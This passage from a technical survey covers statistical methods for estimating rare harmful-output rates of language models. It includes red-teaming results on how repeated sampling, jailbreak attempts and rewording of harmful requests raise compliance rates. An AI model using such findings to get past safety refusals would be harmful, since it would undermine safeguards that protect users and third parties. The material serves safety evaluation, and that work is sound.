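If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.5$, about 13% will survive 1,000 attempts and 4% will survive 10,000.

A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability. This implies that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, which is the same mistake as taking a clean test as proof of safety. Feng and colleagues compared this method with SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of attack method, model and grader. They predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, and took the true rates from 10,000 attempts per request. The average error was 12.0 percentage points for the simple method and 1.7 for SABER. In one case the true rate was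 92.6%, and the simple method predicted 77.2% while SABER predicted 89.4%.

These errors are much smaller than the errors in forecasting the riskiest prompt, partly because the task is easier. The requests stay the same, the extrapolation covers only a factor of ten, and the answer is an average over many requests instead of a single extreme. SABER also depends on the opposite end of the risk distribution, because after many attempts all the vulnerable requests have already succeeded, and the curve then depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero.

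The data are also least informative there. A request with a 0.01% chance of success has a 99% chance of failing all 100 attempts, so it looks just like a request that never succeeds. Over a million attempts, however, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The beta distribution assumes that every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues give a variant in which a fixed share of requests never does, so the predicted success rate levels off below 100%. The beta model passed their goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve combinations, and the remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

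Testing more requests reduces the uncertainty more reliably than making more attempts per request, because requests differ from one another. In one simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### When is extrapolation defensible?

All these forecasts are valid only if the tested prompts are a random sample of the future ones. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the prompts from past use or a small trial release, but didn't study what happens if the kinds of prompts change after the test. Prompts that experts wrote to be difficult aren't a random sample of future ones, so a line through their top scores describes only what would happen if the experts kept writing similar prompts.

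A random sample must also be large enough to include the kinds of prompts on which the system performs worst. If a kind makes up one in 10,000 prompts, the rule of three gives a sample size of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single prompt still gives little evidence of how bad the worst results for that kind could be.

Testers can check part of the forecast on their own data. With 1,000 measured prompts, they can draw 100 at random, forecast the highest risk among the other 900, and repeat this with many random splits. If the forecasts are often too low, the line describes the tail poorly, and extending it further makes no sense. Accurate forecasts support extrapolating by a factor of nine. Jones and colleagues found experimental support for factors of up to about 1,000 for the kinds of prompts they tested. They argue that forecasts for billions of prompts would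 need only slightly more extrapolation on a log scale. That seems optimistic, since a kind of prompt too rare to appear among 100,000 could still appear thousands of times among billions.

Even a well-checked forecast is more useful as a warning than as an upper bound, because nothing guarantees that the true risk lies below it 95% of the time. If tests on 1,000 harmless-looking prompts lead to a forecast of 50% risk for the worst of 100,000, the developer has good reason to look for that prompt before release. But a low forecast doesn't justify promising that no such prompt exists.

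Extrapolating from tested slices to untested ones is even harder. Suppose the hundred topics in the running example were a random sample of everything users ask about. With the best-fitting beta prior from the shrinkage calculation, the worst of 10,000 topics would have a failure rate of about 4%. With the wider Beta(2, 98) prior, which fits the data nearly as well, it would be about 11%. Under either prior, a topic with a failure rate of 30%, like voice-cloning scams in the first section, would be practically impossible. Testers also rarely pick topics at random, because they tend to list the ones they already worry about.

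## Can rare failures be made common and then reweighted?

To forecast the worst untested prompt, a tester must first measure the query risks of the tested ones, and small risks take many samples to measure. If a prompt produces a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails much more often. The tester can compute how likely each model is to produce each output, and uses these probabilities to reduce the weight of each failure and estimate the original model's failure rate.

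### How reweighting works

Take a single prompt. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the target model (the one under test) writes the output $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal writes it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the grader counts $y$ as a failure and 0 otherwise. The query risk $p$ is the total probability of all harmful outputs, and it stays the same if we multiply and divide by $Q(y)$:

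$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal. So the tester draws $n$ outputs from it, gives each one the weight $w = P(y)/Q(y)$, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h(y_i)$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target model can. The weights are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. But the tester needs access to both models' token probabilities.

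The savings can be enormous. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million outputs to measure with a relative error of 10%. Now suppose a proposal fails 20% of the time and writes every harmful output 2,000 times as often as the target model does. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 400 outputs would contain about 80 failures, for an estimate of

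$$\frac{80 \times 1/2000}{400} = 0.0001$$

The only uncertainty left is in the number of failures, and with 400 outputs its relative error is 10%.

### Uneven weights

An even better proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target model: $Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/p$. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single output would give $p$ exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing which outputs are harmful and how likely they are, but a good proposal comes close to it by failing often and in ways that resemble the target model's failures.

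Let $r$ be the proposal's failure rate, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of its failures' weights divided by their mean. The squared relative error is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{r} - 1\right)$$

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Sampling from | Variation in weights ($c$) | Outputs needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0 | 999,900 |
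| Proposal that fails 20% of the time | 0 | 400 |
| The same | 1 | 900 |
| The same | 3 | 4,900 |
| The same | 10 | 50,400 |

Weights tend to vary more as outputs get longer. If the proposal gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability 1% higher than the target model does, it makes the whole answer about 145 times as likely.

Testers often describe the damage with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted failures that would give about the same precision:

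$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where the sums run over the failures. Eighty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 80. If one of them has a hundred times the weight of each of the others, it drops to 3.2.

A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one isn't much reassurance, because it covers only the failures that happened to turn up. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that error bars computed from the sampled weights are inherently unreliable for the same purpose. They prove that, under conditions that often hold, the required sample size is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target model's failures to the proposal:

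$$D = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(y)/p}{Q(y)} \text{ over failures written by the target model}$$

For the proposal with even weights, $e^D$ is 5, compared with 10,000 for plain sampling. An estimate starts to be usable at these sample sizes, and 10% precision takes many times more samples. With far fewer than $e^D$ samples, the estimate is probably too low.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate $p$ as failures get rarer and samples larger. If a failure that the target model wrote were added to the proposal's sample, it would contribute $w/n$ to the estimate. The estimate converges if and only if this contribution almost always becomes negligible compared with $p$. The condition concerns the target model's own failures, which the tester can't easily observe.

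### From single tokens to harmful answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They reweighted inputs instead of outputs. Each model always output its most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would produce one particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

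Two versions of importance sampling made inputs likely to produce the rare output more common. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. Both beat a method that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated its tail, and all three beat plain sampling. The random walk worked better on larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton rescaled the estimates with formulas fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a real tester wouldn't have.

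Reweighting inputs could in principle estimate the failure rate of a whole slice, including prompts that the tester would rarely draw. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for harmful prompts can serve as a proposal if the tester can compute the weights. Computing them requires knowing how likely each prompt is in real use. Wu and Hilton avoided needing to estimate this by using artificial inputs whose tokens were independent.

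Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and reweight the outputs, so they estimate query risk. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. The table compares the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

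| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful. The two lowest figures in the last column suggest that its error rate was well below that, at least for those models.

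Angell and colleagues altered each target model to comply with harmful requests more often and used the altered versions as proposals. A version that is too unsafe makes a poor proposal, because its harmful answers are unlike the target's. They therefore mixed in some of the original model's token probabilities and ran a pilot on a tenth of the requests to find the version closest to the ideal proposal. They then used that version for all requests to the same target model.

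With 1,000 outputs per request, most of the estimates agreed with the reference values from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Their reference values are rough, because one failure in 10,000 plain samples is compatible with any risk from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the plain samples, so a request with a risk of 1 in 100,000 appears only if its plain samples happened to contain a failure, which makes its reference value at least ten times too high.

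Angell and colleagues also had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. To check this, they sampled 100 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 100 requests. Only 11% of the requests produced a harmful output in their original wording, compared with 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. These were ordinary outputs from the target model, so the increase isn't just the winner's curse from picking the highest of 25 estimates.

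They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to forecast the worst risk among the others. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of measured prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $m$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^m$$

For example, if 1% of the measured prompts exceed a threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it. The forecasts closely matched the results on the held-out rewrites. But the random split could put rewrites of the same request on both sides, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new requests. Unlike the extreme-value forecasts, this formula also can't predict a risk higher than any in the measured set.

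Better measurements of query risk solve only part of the problem in a worst-slice evaluation. In the running example, sampling 500 outputs for each of the 2,000 prompts would take a million outputs, but it would reveal small risks in the 67 slices that showed no failures. It would help most in slices where every prompt carries some risk. In a patchy slice, where only some prompts are risky, the twenty test prompts may still include none of the risky ones.

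### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A less safe model can also help without any reweighting. In logit-path extrapolation, a 2026 method, the tester blends the target model with a less safe variant in different proportions. The tester measures the failure rate for blends in which failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to the pure target model. Its developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with in that many. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. It also beat importance sampling, but only a version that used the less safe variant directly, without tuning it as Angell and colleagues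 do.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get the slope of the line from one blend instead of several. If $\alpha$ measures how far the blend lies toward the less safe side, and $P(\alpha)$ is its failure rate, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \text{average of } \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y) \text{ over failures } y$$

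where $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability that the blend writes $y$. The tester can compute the right-hand side from the token probabilities of the sampled failures. Suppose 12% of a blend's outputs fail, and the slope implies that each step toward the target model makes failures five times rarer. If the target model is five steps away, the estimated failure rate is about 0.004%.

They tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code, and compared the estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. In 29 of the 41, the model had to complete a single short expression, and the extrapolated rate was typically off by a factor of 1.36. A tuned importance-sampling method was typically off by a factor of only 1.19, but it needed about four times as many graded outputs. The other 12 involved whole functions,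 which can fail in more than one way, and the two methods made very different mistakes on them.

### Failures that the proposal rarely writes

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt about forged prescriptions once in 10,000 attempts. In 90% of these failures it first objects and then helps anyway, and in the other 10% it helps at once. A less safe proposal helps at once 20% of the time, but it objects and then helps only once in 100,000 attempts. The weights are then

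$$\text{helps at once: } \frac{0.00001}{0.2} = 0.00005 \qquad \text{objects, then helps: } \frac{0.00009}{0.00001} = 9$$

A sample of 400 outputs has a 99.6% chance of containing no failures of the second kind. In that case, the tester sees about 80 failures with identical weights and reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, but the true risk is ten times higher. In the remaining 0.4% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 9 pushes the estimate above 2%, more than 200 times too high. The estimate is unbiased because these rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

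Under the condition from Beh and colleagues, this proposal needs far more than 90,000 outputs, compared with far more than 10,000 for plain sampling. The proposal makes failures 2,000 times more common, but it also makes the measurement harder because most of those failures are unlike the ones the original system usually produces.

Both kinds of error appear in the results from Reichherzer and colleagues. In the table, coverage is the share of the target model's failures whose exact code also appeared in the sample from the less safe blend. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the direct count, so a perfect estimate is 1.

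| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | Reweighted estimate | Extrapolated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 99% | 2.9% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so the estimate looked precise. The interval came from a bootstrap, which can't include kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. In the second row, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate eleven times too high. Extrapolation did much better in both cases, but it was about eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fifth. A tester can't calculate the coverage in advance, because that requires a large sample of the target model's own failures.

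The method from Angell and colleagues did worse in an independent test than in their own. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own splitting method on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 outputs per request. The Angell method's average estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high, and the effective sample size for the last request was 1. For the first two requests, only about 2% of the sampled outputs were failures, a lower rate than the target model's own, so the proposal had not made failures more common. Plain sampling with the same number of outputs would have had a relative error of less than 20% for these two requests. A better-tuned proposal might have done better, so this is mainly evidence that tuning can fail.

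Another test by Liu and colleagues shows how misleading a high effective sample size can be. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from a given opening, which happens about once in 80,000 attempts. The proposal produced a toxic story 45% of the time. The effective sample size was 747, which suggests a relative error of about 4%, but over 40 runs the standard deviation of the estimates was more than twice their average.

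Changing the definition of a failure can also make a good proposal's estimates inaccurate. For another story opening, the original estimate was 3% too high. Liu and colleagues then lowered the toxicity score that counts as a failure and reused the same outputs. The estimates got worse as the definition widened, until they were 58% too low. The proposal had been tuned to write extremely toxic stories, so it seldom wrote the milder ones that now also counted as failures.

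In a worst-slice evaluation, these errors can change which slice looks worst. A single proposal for all slices will probably work well where the failures are familiar, but underestimate the failure rate of a slice where the model fails in an unusual way. One failure with a huge weight can also make an ordinary slice look worst. Fresh outputs from the target model would expose this false alarm, but they would not reveal the slice that the proposal missed.

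### Why the upper bound doesn't improve

Testers can limit the weights by sampling a share $a$ of whole outputs from the target model and the rest from the less safe one. This mixture produces every output at least $a$ times as often as the target model does, so no weight can exceed $1/a$. If half of the outputs come from the target model, the weight of 9 in the forged-prescription example falls to 1.8.

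Mixing the two models token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much weaker guarantee. If the target model contributes 90% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, the weight of a whole output can be as high as $0.9^{-200}$, or about 1.4 billion. Because the weight is bounded, the estimate is guaranteed to converge eventually, but not within a practical number of samples.

Even mixing in whole outputs doesn't give a better upper bound than plain testing. If the target model's risk is $p$, the combined proposal fails at least $ap$ of the time, and the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ outputs is at most $(1-ap)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

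$$p \;\le\; \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{a} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{an}$$

This is the rule of three with $an$ outputs instead of $n$, because only about $an$ of the outputs come from the target model. With 400 clean outputs, half of them from the target model, the upper bound is 1.5%. If all 400 had come from the target model, the bound would be 0.75%.

This limit holds however many failures the sample contains, because the target model might have another kind of failure that the less safe model never produces. If that kind has a probability of $3/(an)$, the sample will miss it about 5% of the time. To show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean outputs from the target model, or 60,000 from an even mixture.

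The bound could be much lower if the tester knew that every possible failure had a weight of at most $W$. No failures in $n$ outputs would then imply a risk below about $3W/n$. With $W = 1/2000$, as in the first example, 400 clean outputs would give a bound of less than 4 in a million. But this bound depends on the weights of failures the tester hasn't seen, which they can't check.

### Lower bounds that can't be too high

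Importance sampling is better suited to showing that a model is at least somewhat dangerous. The estimate is never negative, and on average it doesn't exceed the true risk, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true risk. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, even if the proposal distribution is very poor. In the forged-prescription example, the usual estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives a lower bound of 1 in 2 million. If the tester picks the worst of 100 slices, Bonferroni's correction raises the divisor from 20 to 2,000.

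In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute lower bounds on the risk of a harmful answer that have no sampling error. They treat a model's possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. A program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and checks each partial answer with the grader. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the program adds the exact probability of the whole branch to a total. Because the branches don't overlap, the true risk can't be lower than this total, provided the grader is right. If the search misses harmful branches, the bound is lower than it could have been but still valid.

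Adding up the exact probabilities of complete answers would be nearly useless, since any particular long answer is extremely unlikely. Stopping at the first harmful words helps, but the bounds are still tiny. In experiments on small open models, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens each, most of the lower bounds were between about $10^{-34}$ and $10^{-6}$, and a few were zero. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, so its lower bounds were all zero. Some of the experiments graded answers by a short list of forbidden words, so an answer could count as harmful just for containing one of them.

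The method doesn't provide an upper bound, so Nazeri and colleagues calculate one by applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to ordinary samples. These upper bounds are high, from 4% to 28%, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen to a hundred answers. For the prompt with the highest lower bound, that bound was 1.3 in a million and the upper bound was 10%, about 75,000 times as high.

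## Can a rare failure be reached through a series of milder ones?

Splitting estimates the rate of a rare failure by multiplying larger probabilities, each the chance that a case at one level of severity reaches the next. The tester finds mildly bad cases, searches among them for worse ones, and repeats until some are failures. This requires only the target model and a graded severity score, such as how much usable help an answer about forged prescriptions gives. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't require a second, less safe model that fails in the same ways as the target model.

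*Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces the idea to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. The modern version is called subset simulation or adaptive multilevel splitting, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

### From mild to severe

Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 and counts 80 or more as a failure. To keep things simple, suppose also that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The tester then works with sets of 200 prompts:

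1. Draw 200 random prompts from the slice and score the answers.
2. Find the score that the top tenth (20 prompts) reach. This is the next threshold.
3. Starting from those 20 prompts, generate 180 new ones that also reach the threshold, for a new set of 200.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the set are failures, and then count the failures.

In step 3, a program makes small random changes to a prompt. It favors likely prompts over unlikely ones and accepts a change only if the new answer still reaches the threshold. If it rejects a change, it counts the old prompt again. This keeps the set in the same proportions as the original slice, so splitting doesn't need weights.

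A run might go like this:

| Set of prompts | Next threshold | Share that reach it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random prompts | 15 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 200 that score at least 15 | 35 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 200 that score at least 35 | 60 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 200 that score at least 60 | 80 (failure) | 20% (40 prompts) | 0.0002 |

The estimated failure rate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$, or 1 in 5,000. The run took $200 + 3 \times 180 = 740$ evaluations. At that rate, testing 740 random prompts instead would have had an 86% chance of finding no failures.

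If all the prompts in each set were independent, the squared relative error would be roughly the sum of the squared relative errors of the four steps:

$$\frac{1}{200}\left(3 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} + \frac{0.8}{0.2}\right) = 0.155$$

That is a relative error of 39%, and plain sampling would need about 32,000 prompts to match it. Splitting's advantage grows as failures get rarer, because a failure ten times rarer takes only one more set of prompts. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples with plain sampling and about 100,000 with splitting.

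The prompts aren't independent, though, because each starting point produces a family of ten similar ones. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and each set after the first gives only as much information as about 36 independent prompts. This doubles the relative error to about 81%. Plain sampling would still need about 7,700 prompts to match that error, so splitting is worthwhile, but an error bar that ignored the correlation would be far too narrow.

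### Answers that never end

Step 3 is difficult with text because changing one word can turn a sentence into nonsense. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by generating artificial prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula, based on the vocabulary of another model (the surrogate), to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a nearby prompt. The tester needs only the target model's answers, so the method also works on commercial models.

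They measured two wasteful behaviors: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that are almost entirely repetition. For each behavior, they tested ten open-weight models with two surrogates each, which gave 40 estimated rates in total, ranging from 0.04% to 100%. They also tested two commercial models for very long answers and estimated rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The Claude estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one very long answer.

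The paper highlights estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but those didn't use splitting. In 16 of the 40 cases, at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts produced the behavior, so the program reported that fraction as its estimate. The other 24 cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. In 13 of these, the estimated rate was above 1%, which 1,900 random prompts would also have measured reasonably well.

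To check the method, Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the estimates five times each and compared them with plain sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. The researchers don't claim accuracy for rates much lower than the ones they checked.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in real use. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave very long answers to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.9% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the random prompts with a safety filter. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and say the results don't estimate how common the behavior is among users.

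### When the score doesn't lead to the failure

Splitting works only if cases with a higher severity score are closer to failing. Answer length met this condition fairly well. For Qwen3-14B, the thresholds rose from 440 tokens to 645 and then jumped to 20,000, because answers that didn't stop early tended to run on until the limit. About a third of the prompts in the last set produced such answers, so moderately long answers did lead to ones that reached the limit.

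The method can't use a simple pass-or-fail score, because if all 200 prompts pass, they tie and there is no top tenth to select. Partial ties also cause errors. If 60 of the 200 prompts share the highest score, that score becomes the threshold and 30% of the prompts reach it, but the program still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is three times too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't correct for ties. In one run with different settings, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two sets in a row, and they gave no estimate.

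The most dangerous case is a failure that has no milder versions. Suppose one forged-prescription prompt in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model help fully, while the model flatly refuses prompts with anything close to that phrase. The total failure rate is then 0.12%, with 0.02% from the gradual route in the table and 0.1% from the phrase. The first 200 prompts have an 82% chance of missing the phrase. If they miss it, the program follows the partly helpful answers away from the phrase and reports 0.02%, which is six times too low. If they include it, copies of the prompt containing it soon fill the later sets, and the estimate is about 0.5%, which is four times too high. With 740 random prompts, the tester would have a 52% chance of seeing the phrase work at least once.

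The upper bound that holds without assumptions also gets looser. Only the first 200 prompts are independent draws from the slice, so if none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%. If all 740 prompts were drawn at random and none failed, the bound would be 0.4%. A slice with sudden failures could easily look like the safest when slices are compared.

A tester could try to learn a better score from data, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that such a score must be informative even for outputs that don't fail, and that rare failures provide very few examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues learned a score from labeled failures and normal cases, then tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits that sometimes misreads slightly altered images. The true error rate averaged 0.40%. Five versions of the learned score all gave 0.40%,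 while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%, which Wang's team attributes to badly chosen thresholds. A score learned from known failures may still rate a new kind of failure as normal.

If a high score doesn't quite coincide with a real failure, Wang and colleagues correct the result with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{rate of high scores} \times \frac{\text{share of high scores that are failures}}{\text{share of failures with high scores}}$$

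If high scores occur at a rate of 0.02%, half of them are failures, and 80% of failures score high, the failure rate is 0.0125%. The 80% is hard to measure because it requires a representative sample of failures, including those that don't score high. The correction from the high-score rate to the failure rate also depends on the kind of prompt. When Wang and colleagues applied a correction measured on one kind of prompt to another, the error was about 42%, compared with 3% after they measured it again.

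### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues use the same approach as e-processes to handle thresholds that depend on the data and a tester who may stop at any point. After each step, they consider the ratio of the running estimate to the true probability of getting that far. If no step's estimated share is too high on average, Ville's inequality implies that this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

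The inequality, which Wang and colleagues call an upper envelope, limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate. It therefore gives a lower bound on the true rate, although the paper at one point describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound. An estimate of 1 in 5,000 implies, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 1 in 100,000. This bound divides the estimate by 20, as the one for importance sampling did, and is just as loose.

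The guarantee also covers only the steps that the tester completed. If the tester in the example stops after two steps, the guarantee applies to the chance of a score of at least 35, not to the chance of a failure. And it depends on the assumption about the estimated shares, which can fail in small samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the direction of the error from theory in that case, and they rely on their experiments, where the estimates were close to the reference values.

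### Is it worse to be too high or too low?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a very small language model outputs a particular token. They chose 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their program changes the 512 internal values from which the model computes its next token, rather than the input text. The severity score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. This score rises smoothly toward the event, but few harmful behaviors would have a score that does.

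Splitting was compared with Wu and Hilton's importance sampling and with an extrapolation method that recombines parts of observed internal values as if the parts were independent. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low.

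Which method is best therefore depends on the cost of each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu measure it with a loss function. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$,

$$\text{loss} = p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same for common and rare events. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. These are the losses when $\varepsilon$ is negligible:

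| Estimate | Loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss with $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. Without it, a single zero would make a method's average loss infinite at $\alpha = 2$. It also means testers don't need to rescale the estimates first, as Wu and Hilton did. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a loss of about 3,000 with the $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used for $\alpha = 2$. The exact penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but the ranking of splitting and extrapolation hardly changed when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

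The ranking did reverse when they changed $\alpha$. The table gives average losses, which are comparable only between methods at the same $\alpha$.

| Model | Splitting, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Extrapolation, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha = 2$ | Extrapolation, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

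When overestimates and underestimates count equally, splitting does clearly better than extrapolation on two models and slightly better on the third. When underestimates count more, extrapolation does better on all three, because its errors are usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha = 1.5$ for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

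Some of splitting's wins at $\alpha = 1.5$ are uncertain because the true rates are also estimates. A rate of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, so its relative error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the least reliable rates, splitting no longer won consistently. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as extrapolation.

Five splitting runs on the same token usually produced nearly the same estimate, even when all of them were far too low, so repeating the runs would not have exposed the bad estimates. The errors probably came from the distribution that Parulekar and Liu had fitted to the internal values. On the hardest type of input, one of twelve estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with their distribution, compared with eleven of twelve with a normal distribution, which has thinner tails.

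Errors that vary from slice to slice may harm a worst-slice evaluation more than a steady bias does. If every slice's estimate is ten times too high, the worst slice still ranks worst, and the developer loses some time on false alarms. If the estimates are right on average but one slice's is 1,000 times too low, the evaluation misses that slice, even if the developer multiplies all the estimates by a safety factor of ten.

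## Which shared assumptions can break every one of these bounds?

Every method so far assumes that the grader judges outputs correctly, that the test prompts resemble what users will send, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If any of these is false, the bounds can be wrong, and more tests will narrow them without correcting the error. Other assumptions matter only to certain methods. For instance, the exact bounds for a slice need independent prompts, and extrapolation needs the tail to keep its shape.

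### Graders that make mistakes

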